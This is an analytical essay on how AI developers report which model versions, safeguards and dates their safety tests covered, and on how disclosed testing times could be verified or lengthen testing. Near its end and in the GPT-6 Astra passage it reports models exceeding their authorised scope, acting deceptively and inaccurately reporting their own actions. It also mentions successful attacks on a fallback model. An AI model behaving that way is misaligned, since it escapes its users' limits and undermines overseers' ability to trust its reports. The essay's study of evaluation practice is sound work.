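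Testing a version without safeguards can still underestimate what a model can do, because removing refusals can damage its abilities. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 scored better with its mitigations than without them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both versions.

Tests of safeguards and behaviour depend much more on the exact configuration. Testing a helpful-only version doesn't show how often the released model refuses, and a new system prompt can make the results better or worse. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Those results would overstate how well the same model handles such requests when a business uses it without the instructions.

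| Difference in the tested version | Result of an ability test | Result of a safeguard or behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Probably too low | Unreliable in either direction |
| No refusal training | Usually an upper estimate, unless the change damaged the model | Does not apply to the released model's refusals |
| Classifiers off | Usually an upper estimate | Covers only the model's own refusals |
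| Fewer tools | Probably too low | May miss harmful actions that need those tools |
| Different system prompt | Unreliable in either direction | Unreliable in either direction |

A helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint may score higher than the released model because it doesn't refuse requests, or lower because its training was incomplete. Readers therefore can't treat its score as an upper estimate without further evidence.

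### How developers describe the tested version

In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports results from the "final snapshots" unless it specifies otherwise. This default is sensible, but the exceptions are hard to follow. In its summary of findings on catastrophic risk, Anthropic writes that all the evaluations in the section "were run on the final snapshot". Two pages later, it explains that refusals lowered the results of some tests, so "several scores" come from an earlier helpful-only version.

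The affected tests include automated ones on known biological weapons. The model scored 0.81 on one of them, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. The accompanying text refers to the tested model only as Claude Mythos 5.1. The ambiguity about which version was tested matters little here, because Anthropic already applies the safeguards meant for a model that can help with known weapons.

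The choice of version matters more for novel weapons, where Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its danger threshold. Anthropic ran the automated tests for that threshold on the final version, but the experts who tested the model by hand generally used an earlier helpful-only version, which Anthropic calls "representative". Anthropic suspects that this earlier version had more pronounced weaknesses than the final one. If so, the experts worked with a less capable model than the one Anthropic released, and their findings were not an upper estimate of the released model's abilities. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final version and kept its conclusion, but acknowledged that the problem modestly reduced its confidence.

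This frank account lets readers judge the evidence for themselves, but "earlier" could mean two days or two months. Anthropic probably kept the same default for the next version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the introductory section of the November card and those of previous cards.

OpenAI sometimes states which safeguards were active. *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement, compares two models on whether they exceed their instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI does not specify in this comparison whether Astra's production safeguards were on. If they were, they might account for part of the improvement.

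Google put a date in the name of its May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which helps outsiders tell it from the March version. But Google reused some March results for the May version, so readers also need to know which version produced each result.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM, the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, covers much of this information. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which they refined with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full and half a point for meeting it partly.

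To earn half a point for the model version, a developer must identify the version used in each test. It must also state whether any tested version was identical to the released one and whether the full set of safeguards was in place. If it tested only other versions, a full point requires an estimate of how their capabilities differ from the released model's.

There is no established method for estimating how much the tested and final versions differ. A developer can run both on a benchmark that still has room for higher scores, or describe the additional training and its likely effect. A brief qualitative comparison is also acceptable, which is a lenient standard. OpenAI's 2025 statement that its tested checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models might have qualified.

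Under a separate STREAM criterion, developers must list the safeguards active during each test and state whether evaluators tried to get around them. For full credit, they must also describe how rigorous the attempts were, for example by reporting the time spent. The sample answer reports six weeks and 240 person-hours, equivalent to one person working full time.

The standard does not require the date of a checkpoint, though its sample answer gives dates and times to the second. The sample answer also mixes date formats, which is why a rule should prescribe one. It includes both 15/12/2024 and 1/20/2025, so a third date, 1/11/2024, could mean 1 November or 11 January.

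In October 2025, Reed and colleagues assessed OpenAI's o3 report, Anthropic's Claude 4 report and Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They scored each chemical or biological benchmark separately, and the number of relevant criteria depended on the type of test.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 for long-form biological questions |
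| Claude 4 (Opus 4) | At most 11 of 23 for any benchmark |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any benchmark |

Across the three reports, developers met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly for at least one benchmark, including eight in full. They could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another, but none met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question and fully describing how evaluators drew out the model's abilities.

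The scores concern reporting in general, so they don't show how well each company identified its model versions. All three reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose the companies because they already published relatively detailed information. Two analysts independently assessed most of the benchmarks, but only one initially assessed Gemini's. The group then discussed every judgement and invited the companies to object.

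The comparison also shows that developers need to identify the version of the test. The o3 and Gemini reports both used an early variant of SecureBio's virology test, with slightly different questions from the final one. In Anthropic's 2026 card, Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old implementation of the virology test (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the updated one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, but a reader who compared scores from different implementations could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

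### What a usable identifier contains

An identifier has to distinguish one checkpoint from every other. A stable internal name is enough if the developer never reuses it. A hash is more precise. It is a string, typically 64 characters long, computed from a checkpoint's exact weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, so a developer can publish it without revealing them.

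A fingerprint shows only whether two files are identical. Developers often convert weights to a more compact number format so that a model is cheaper to run. This changes the fingerprint even if the model's answers barely change. The developer therefore also has to describe how the versions are related.

The identifier must also cover the model's configuration. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends reporting the model's version, its system prompt and other settings that could affect the results. If a second AI model scored the answers, evaluators should identify that model's version too.

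The first section's invented entry concerned biological-risk tests on a checkpoint of 26 February, followed by the release of a later checkpoint on 19 March. A fuller version might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and fingerprint | Checkpoint C14, with its 64-character hash |
| Date fixed | 26 February |
| Relation to released version | Earlier than C17, the released checkpoint; C17 scored 2 points higher on the same biology benchmark |
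| Configuration tested | Classifiers off; web search on; standard system prompt |
| Changes before release | Further training until 15 March; new biology classifier on 17 March |
| Changes after release | System prompt revised on 2 April; biological-risk tests not repeated |

A reader could see that the tests probably understate the released model's biological ability slightly, and that they did not cover the new classifier. In the 28-day example, separate identifiers would stop the developer from counting the 20 days spent on the earlier checkpoint as testing of the final one.

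### Updates under the same name and public change logs

A developer can update a released model's weights, system prompt or classifiers without giving it a new name. The safety report may then describe a system that customers no longer use. Researchers who repeat a published test and get a different score cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the model has changed.

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after an export ban, many users thought it had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the weights were the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. A fingerprint of Fable's weights would not have revealed this rerouting. In Anthropic's tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, paddo also reports, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A testing record for a product that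 reroutes tasks should therefore identify both models.

Under SB 53, only a "substantially modified" model needs a new transparency report, so a public change log may be the only record of smaller updates. OpenAI includes a change log in its GPT-6.2 system card, and Anthropic has put one at the front of several of its system cards.

Many entries in Anthropic's logs record corrections to the document, not changes to the model, but some of these corrections still matter for identifying versions. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Without the log, someone who had saved the original card could not easily have discovered that these figures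 named the wrong configuration.

The Fable 5 log also records a change to the product. Two days after the card was published, Anthropic noted that the card described the "initial version" of its safeguards on developing frontier language models. Anthropic also clarified that some concerns in the card's model welfare section applied to the "prior version", so readers could see which findings concerned the old safeguards.

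A log that supports a testing record should separate changes to the system from corrections to the text. Each entry should give the date, the part of the system that changed and the new fingerprint if the weights changed. It should also state which evaluations the developer repeated and which older results it still relies on. Developers can leave out details that would help attackers, such as the exact phrases that trigger a classifier.

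Developers may reasonably object that they adjust classifiers too often to log every change. They could group routine adjustments into a periodic entry, but should log each change to the weights or the fallback model separately, because either kind of change could invalidate earlier results on what the system can do.

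## Checking that a published testing record is true

A developer could fill in every field of a testing record and lie in several of them. Readers can catch some false entries just by checking the dates against a calendar. Others would be found only if someone inspected the developer's files or an employee reported them.

### Contradictions within the record

The easiest check is to look for entries that contradict each other. In the invented record used earlier, the developer saved a checkpoint on 26 February and ran biological-risk tests on it from 1 to 12 March. If the record listed 20 February as the first day of testing, the developer would be claiming to have tested a checkpoint that did not yet exist.

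Readers can use arithmetic to find other problems. The same record lists 160 staff hours in 12 days. One person working eight hours every day would reach only 96, so the tests probably needed at least two people. In the 28-day example, the automated suite used 24,000 chip hours in two days, which means about 500 chips ran day and night. That is plausible for a frontier developer. If the record had listed a thousand times as many hours, the suite would have needed 500,000 chips, and readers could reasonably ask how the developer got them.

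Anyone can run these checks on the day the record comes out, and software can run them for every model at once. They mostly catch mistakes, such as a swapped day and month, because a developer that wants to deceive can pass them just by making its false dates agree with one another.

### Dates from independent evaluators

Inventing a date is riskier when someone else publishes the real one. For instance, SecureBio's published dates for its work on GPT-6.2 Astra span less than three weeks. If OpenAI claimed that SecureBio had tested the model for three months, any reader could spot the discrepancy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, gives its assessment window of 16 February to 16 March 2026 at the top.

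A mismatch may have an innocent explanation. The two figures for METR's work on o3, for example, probably differ because one counts working days and the other calendar days. Vague statements are harder to test. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 and the "final launch candidate models". An assessor who reported never receiving the final version would not be contradicting OpenAI, because OpenAI did not say that every assessor received both.

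The comparison works only for testing by outside evaluators who publish their dates.

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members evaluate AI systems, has tried to standardise what evaluators disclose. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. For example, the system's provider must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. METR, SecureBio and the nonprofit research lab Transluce were early adopters.

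Evaluators use AEF-1 to report the conditions they worked under, but it is unclear whether the standard requires them to state how many days they had. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that cites AEF-1 as an example of good terms, calls for openness about methods, findings, "the nature of their access" and the broader terms of the evaluation. An evaluator could arguably meet those terms by describing what it was allowed to see, without giving any dates. METR published both a checklist and a testing window for its *Frontier Risk Report*, but it may have included the window voluntarily. A disclosure rule should therefore explicitly require evaluators' dates.

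Readers also need reason to trust the evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AEF-1 checklist for its loopholes. One question covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month, or who is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator in a METR assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR still recorded "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, although the checklist question did not cover them.

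Bak-Coleman adds that the standard cannot stop evaluators from worrying about whether a company will invite them back. This pressure is more likely to soften a judgement than to change a date or duration, because calling a "serious" risk "moderate" is not quite lying, whereas reporting nine days of testing as twenty would be. An evaluator could still leave the number of days out of the report.

### Time-stamped logs

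The developer's computers hold better evidence about internal testing. Software that schedules work on a large cluster of chips normally records when each job began and ended, how many chips it used and which files it loaded. An inspector could compare these records with the published testing dates and durations.

The weakness is that the developer controls the logs and could edit them before the inspector arrives. A fingerprint, of the kind that can identify a checkpoint, makes later editing detectable:

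1. At the end of each day, the developer computes a hash of that day's log together with the previous day's hash.
2. It deposits the hash with an outside party, which notes the time.
3. Months later, an inspector asks for the log and computes the hash again. If anyone has changed a single character, the two strings will not match.

Because each hash includes the one before it, the developer cannot rewrite the record for 5 March without also changing the hashes for every later day, which the outside party already holds.

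This method would catch a developer that backdated a test, swapped one checkpoint for another after the fact, or made its testing window look longer by counting from a single early question. But a hash proves only that the log has not changed since the deposit. The entries could have been false when the developer made them, and a job labelled "biological evaluation" may not have done anything useful. Experts who read transcripts or supervise a laboratory study may leave little trace in a cluster's log, so their work needs a separate record.

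Developers could start doing this now, as the technique is old and cheap. Finding someone with the right to inspect the logs is harder. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only text that a developer redacts from its published documents. A testing record would need its own retention rule, or the logs might be gone by the time anyone asked for them.

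### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, a few outsiders began getting access to such files. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

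OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

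The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Assessor and company | Team or term | Right to publish | Company's right to redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Its risk assessments, with no veto for Anthropic | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports, including the limits of its work | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
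| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic therefore cannot suppress a whole report, but it can still remove a lot from one. It had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

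Under terms that broad, a company could also redact testing dates. It would have a reason to do so before release, because the dates show rivals how close the next model is, but that reason mostly disappears once the model is out. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow only time-limited redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The date of a finished test hardly fits any of these categories.

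The assessors at OpenAI will see much of the material needed to check a testing record. Transluce can review selected alignment evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier runs. Apollo will get training checkpoints and evaluation results, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transcripts and results files often have timestamps, so comparing a sample with the published dates would take little extra time. But this would add to the assessors' work, since Apollo is studying whether models try to subvert human control, and Transluce is studying how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception.

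Written evidence matters because one of Apollo's conditions prevents it from publishing what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a test took two days, not the ten that OpenAI published. If OpenAI declines to attest to this, Apollo can report the refusal, but it needs a log to report the two days. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.

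All of these assessors are there by invitation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Legislators who want testing dates checked could include that task in such a standard.

### The case for audits

Unlike these pilots, an audit has the fixed task of verifying what the company claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) makes the case for such audits. It argues that publishing more information cannot by itself justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself. Financial auditors solve a similar problem by reading private accounts and publishing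 a conclusion that investors can rely on. Frontier AI auditors would do the same for safety claims, using model internals, governance records, data on how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff.

To audit a testing record, someone would have to pick entries from it and look for the matching jobs in the logs, which would catch tests that never took place. They would also have to pick jobs from the logs and look for them in the record, to catch tests that the developer left out, perhaps because the results were bad. The checks that take less work don't reliably find these omissions.

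Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth. An audit today could therefore find sloppy or inconsistent records, but a determined developer might still fool the auditors.

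Testing dates should be among the easier things to audit, because the date of a finished test does not change. Conclusions about an AI system are harder to rely on, since Brundage and colleagues warn that they can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to gain if demand for such work grows. That is a reason to want their proposed "auditor of auditors", a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, though it does not undermine the argument about confidential evidence.

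The same argument supports the common criticism that SB 53 provides no systematic verification. The act prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but California does not require anyone to check transparency reports routinely, so the state would have to learn of a false date some other way. The Midas Project could see that OpenAI's system cards contained no risk tiers, but a reader cannot tell a false date from a true one just by looking at it. California's approach spares developers the cost of audits at a time when qualified auditors are scarce. Illinois is taking the alternative approach, with annual audits of large developers beginning in 2028. Those audits cover compliance with the Illinois act, so they would check testing dates only if the act or a developer's framework required those dates.

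### Staff who know the record is false

Logs and audits depend largely on what the developer wrote down. If a manager has staff enter ten days for work that took four, testimony from those staff may be the only reliable evidence. Staff also know things a log does not contain, such as whether anybody read the transcripts.

A published record gives testers specific claims they can dispute. The OpenAI testers who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 described a general decline in testing time, and the company could reply in equally general terms. If OpenAI had published dates for each evaluation, a tester could have checked them against a calendar and reported any that were wrong, and an investigator could then have checked those dates in the logs.

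The risk that staff will expose a false record is a stronger deterrent for large tests. Dozens of people could have recognized a false date for Microsoft's red-teaming of GPT-5, but only two engineers may know when an automated test suite ran. Staff may also misjudge the total if they know only their own part of the testing.

Reporting that a developer published a false date can end a person's career. SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations, and people who work with developers in Europe can use the AI Office's reporting tool. But an outside tester is usually not the developer's employee and may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to limit such agreements and to protect embedded evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits. It also asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A disclosure rule could go further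 by voiding any contract term that stops a tester from correcting a published date.

### Are dates too easy to falsify?

A developer could publish false testing dates, but it could also falsify any other statement in a safety report, and most of those are harder to check.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey about the model's use inside the company. METR (2026) reviewed this argument using non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also found that, even without this error, the survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.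 The expert reviewers could use confidential documents to correct the count, but they still had to use their judgement to decide whether the conclusion was right.

The date a test began is a matter of fact, and several records may show it, including the cluster's log, the testers' emails and the invoices for rented computing power. A developer that falsified the date would have to alter all of these records or hope that nobody compared them. The false date would also be harder to defend in court than an optimistic estimate of risk, because SB 53's good-faith exception could cover such an estimate but would probably not cover a wrong count of days.

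The objection is stronger against some parts of the record than others. An inspector can check a checkpoint's hash exactly by recomputing it from the saved weights. Dates and computing time come from logs. Staff hours are the least reliable figure, because someone has to estimate the total afterwards unless testers fill in timesheets. But they are also the main protection against a developer stretching the testing window, which it can do without falsifying any dates. An inspector with limited time should therefore start with staff hours, and the rule should require testers to record them as they work.

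## Whether publishing testing times would lengthen testing

Publishing even accurate testing times will make a developer test for longer only if people outside the company act on them. Someone must read the figures and be able to tell a short test from an adequate one. That reader must then penalize the developer for testing too briefly, perhaps by cancelling a contract or opening an investigation, and the developer must foresee the penalty while it is still deciding when to stop testing. If any of these steps fails, disclosure will inform the public without lengthening testing.

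Campaigners and journalists already read safety reports closely enough to notice a missing card or risk tier, and the EU Code's 20 business days gives them a rough standard for judging a published testing time. It is less clear that they can penalize a developer for a short one. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a critical essay on SB 53, describes the usual theory that customers and investors leave companies that reveal bad practices, and that other companies behave well to protect their reputations. The essay expresses doubt that this will work for frontier AI unless the state adds enforcement and performance standards. It notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels did not end the obesity epidemic. These examples don't show that disclosure had no effect, since both problems might have been worse without it. A rule on testing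 times could be worthwhile even if it added only a few useful days, so a great deal depends on what another day is worth to the developer.

### When another day of testing pays

A developer that considers only its own interests will keep testing until another day of testing is worth less to it than a day's delay costs. Testing benefits the developer by finding faults it can fix before launch, which spares it lawsuits, bad publicity and emergency repairs. Testers usually find the obvious faults early, so each day of testing tends to be worth less than the one before.

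Let *b(n)* be the value to the developer of the *n*th day of testing, and *c* the developer's loss from delaying the release by a day. The developer stops after the last day on which *b(n)* ≥ *c*. Publishing testing times adds a second benefit, *s(n)*, the criticism and lost business that the developer avoids by testing for an *n*th day. The developer then keeps testing as long as *b(n)* + *s(n)* ≥ *c*.

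To illustrate how much *s* matters, suppose the first day of testing is worth $20 million to the developer, the second day $10 million, and the *n*th day $20 million divided by *n*.

| Cost of a day's delay | Loss avoided per extra day because of publication | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | None | 10 |
| $2 million | $0.25 million | 11 |
| $2 million | $1 million | 20 |
| $4 million | None | 5 |
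| $4 million | $1 million | 6 |

In the last two rows, a rival is about to launch and delay costs twice as much. The same scrutiny then adds one day of testing, compared with ten when no rival launch is imminent. If real developers behave this way, publishing testing times will do the least to lengthen testing when it is most rushed.

To lengthen testing, scrutiny must also depend on how long the developer tests. Customers who distrust all AI companies equally may cost a developer a lot of revenue, but they give it no reason to test for longer, because it loses their business whether it tests for 5 days or 50.

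A clear threshold can lengthen testing considerably with little scrutiny. Suppose one large customer buys only models that developers have tested for at least 20 days. Going from 10 days to 20 would cost the developer $20 million in delay and gain it about $13.4 million from fixing faults before launch. A contract that earned it $7 million would cover the difference. But the customer's requirement would give the developer no reason to test for more than 20 days.

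### Why developers do not volunteer the figure

An argument from economics implies that a mandatory rule should be unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that buyers who know a seller is hiding something will assume the worst, which pushes sellers to reveal what they know.

Suppose four developers tested their models for 40, 20, 10 and 2 days, and none has published its figure. Customers who know only the average will assume each tested for 18 days, so the developer with 40 days gains by publishing. The average for the remaining three then falls below 11 days, so the developer with 20 days publishes too. The average for the last two is then 6 days, which gives the developer with 10 days a reason to publish. Only the developer with 2 days stays silent, and customers can then infer its figure.

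Few developers publish how long their own staff tested a model, so at least one of the argument's conditions must fail. The argument requires that customers know the figure exists and notice when it is missing, that developers have an easy and credible way to prove it, and that customers agree on what counts as good news. Testing time meets most of these conditions poorly, because developers have no common way of measuring it, outsiders can rarely check it, and a short test can be a good one.

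People also draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants who held unfavourable information often withheld it, and the participants they withheld it from were not suspicious enough of the silence.

A mandatory rule would remove several of these obstacles, because it would define testing time, require every developer to report it and penalise false entries. But it could not make customers care about the figure. If hospitals and banks have never asked how long a developer tested its model, they may ignore the figure once it is published.

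### Audit hours in South Korea

Company audits are the closest parallel, because investors cannot see how thorough an audit was. Kim and Jeong (2022) report in *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality* that only South Korea and Greece make auditors' hours public. South Korean auditors had long disclosed their total hours. From 2014 they also had to attach details of how many people took part, what they audited and how long it took, according to *Calculating the Audit Fee Based on the Estimated Cost*.

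Between 2011 and 2014, the Korean Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national body, also gave auditors a benchmark. It calculated the average hours the major accounting firms had spent on audits over the previous three years and issued the averages as a guideline. Auditors who fell short faced no penalty.

The guideline ended while disclosure continued, so researchers could examine the two separately. 박 and 곽 (2018), in *한국공인회계사회의 평균감사투입시간 제공효과 분석*, compared how fast audit hours grew at listed companies in 2012–2014 and in 2015–2017. Growth was significantly slower after the guideline ended, and no different from growth before it began. The slowdown was greater outside the four largest audit firms. They conclude that the guideline influenced auditors and that disclosure had no significant effect.

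That conclusion is plausible, but the study's design can't establish it. No comparable group of companies kept its hours secret, so nobody knows how hours would have changed without disclosure. Auditors who had raised their hours to the benchmark might also have stopped adding more even if the guideline had continued. Still, growth slowed just after the more detailed disclosure began, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect from publication.

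South Korea later gave the benchmark legal force. Under a reform that followed several accounting scandals, the institute sets standard hours for different types of company, and if an audit falls far short of them, the authorities can choose the company's auditor. Average hours rose 34%, from 1,526.9 in 2014–2018 to 2,049.8 in 2019–2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement*. Average fees rose 65%. The standard probably caused much of the increase in hours, but the same reform also required the largest listed companies to have their internal accounting controls audited, when previously they had needed only a lighter review.

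It is harder to tell whether the extra hours made audits better. Researchers usually measure audit quality by discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that rely on managers' judgement and can be used to make profits look better. Smaller adjustments suggest a stricter audit. Kim and Jeong compared 2018 with 2019 in a sample of 3,928 annual company accounts and found that the adjustments were smaller under the new standard. Their study had no comparison group, so other events in 2019 could explain the change.

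Their figures for individual companies are also less encouraging than the average. Their measure of audit quality fell at 984 of the 1,936 companies they could follow across both years. They then excluded those 984, so their finding that audit hours rose by 14.34% applies only to the 952 companies where the measure stayed the same or improved.

Other studies are similarly mixed. *신외감법 시행이 감사시간과 감사품질 간의 관계에 미치는 영향*, which covers 9,899 annual company accounts from 2015 to 2020, found that audit hours and quality were more closely linked after the reform, chiefly at companies with good governance or sound finances. *표준감사시간제도 도입과 개선방안에 관한 연구*, a critical review of the standard, found that hours and fees jumped while quality improved little. According to Asia Business Daily, the Korean Accounting Association's evaluation of the reform did not establish that the standard had caused any improvement.

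Some companies seem to want the public record to show a longer audit. *Increasing Audit Effort through the Public Disclosure of Audit Hours* found that Korean companies with higher ratings for environmental, social and governance performance paid for more audit hours from 2011 to 2019. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies might have paid for longer audits even if the hours had stayed private.

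The Korean evidence is fairly strong that a benchmark with consequences lengthens the work, but weak on whether publication alone does. The proposed disclosure rule would therefore depend on a benchmark like the EU's 20-day figure to lengthen testing.

The United States nearly provided a second case. Its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, planned to make audit firms report metrics that included how they divided their hours between the periods before and after a client's year end. Regulators such as the board treat this allocation as a key indicator of audit quality, according to *How hours allocated to year-round auditing procedures affect audit quality*. The board submitted its rules for approval on 22 November 2024 and had withdrawn them by 11 February 2025, as recorded in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed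 Rules* (2025).

Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reports that the accounting industry had widely opposed the rules and that the board wanted final versions the Securities and Exchange Commission would support under the Trump administration. Both projects stayed on the board's agenda. The main US accountants' association argued that the requirements would have harmed capital markets and investors, according to Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics*. The rules never took effect, so they provide no evidence about audit quality. But the opposition to them shows that an industry may strongly oppose publishing figures about its own work, which suggests that it expects someone to use them.

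### Late results in clinical trials

In medical research, published dates let anyone work out which clinical trials' results are late. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome. The register shows when that data collection ended and when the sponsor submitted the results.

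In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked every trial due to report. Of 4,209 trials, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The researchers wrote software to read the register, so they did not need a leak or an inspection. Their team also runs a public website that names the overdue trials.

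Sponsors' on-time reporting had not improved since July 2018, although the website had been running for most of that year and the law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day. The government had not yet collected any fines. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because they employ staff to meet legal deadlines.

This is strong evidence that standardised dates make it easy to hold a whole field to account, because it covers every trial due to report rather than a sample. It also suggests that disclosure may not change behaviour. Outsiders could tell from the dates exactly which sponsors were late, yet many sponsors evidently expected no consequences. The comparison with AI is limited because the trial deadline governs how promptly sponsors report, not how long they study a drug. An AI developer that tested briefly would break no deadline,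 so critics would have a weaker complaint than the one many trial sponsors ignored.

### What OpenAI and Google changed after criticism

The criticism of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 is the closest thing to a test of public pressure on AI developers. OpenAI opened its safety evaluations hub a month after releasing GPT-4.1 without a report. Google expanded its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro within weeks, and eventually said when the UK AI Security Institute had received the model. Both companies had other reasons to publish, so criticism may not have caused all of this, but the timing suggests that bad publicity can lead developers to release documents fairly quickly.

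There is much less evidence that it lengthened testing. METR spent about three weeks on o3, around the time the criticism began, and about three weeks on GPT-5 that summer. SecureBio spent 8 days on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and 19 days on GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November, but the 19 days included retesting after OpenAI fixed a safeguard. All four figures exclude testing by the developers' own staff.

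A supporter of the rule could reply that OpenAI and Google published reports because most of the complaints were about missing reports. If critics had known that a particular test lasted four days, they could have complained about that, and the companies might have responded to that complaint instead. This reply is reasonable, but nobody has tested it yet because developers have still not published their own figures for testing time.

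Extra documents also cost a company much less than extra testing, because a communications team can prepare a web page while the product is on sale, whereas a longer test delays the release. In the invented model above, a company facing criticism that would cost it $1 million might easily publish a page but add only a day of testing if a rival was about to launch.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

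In September 2026 OpenAI went much further than adding a few days to testing when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI confirmed the decision later the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

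Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one measuring whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

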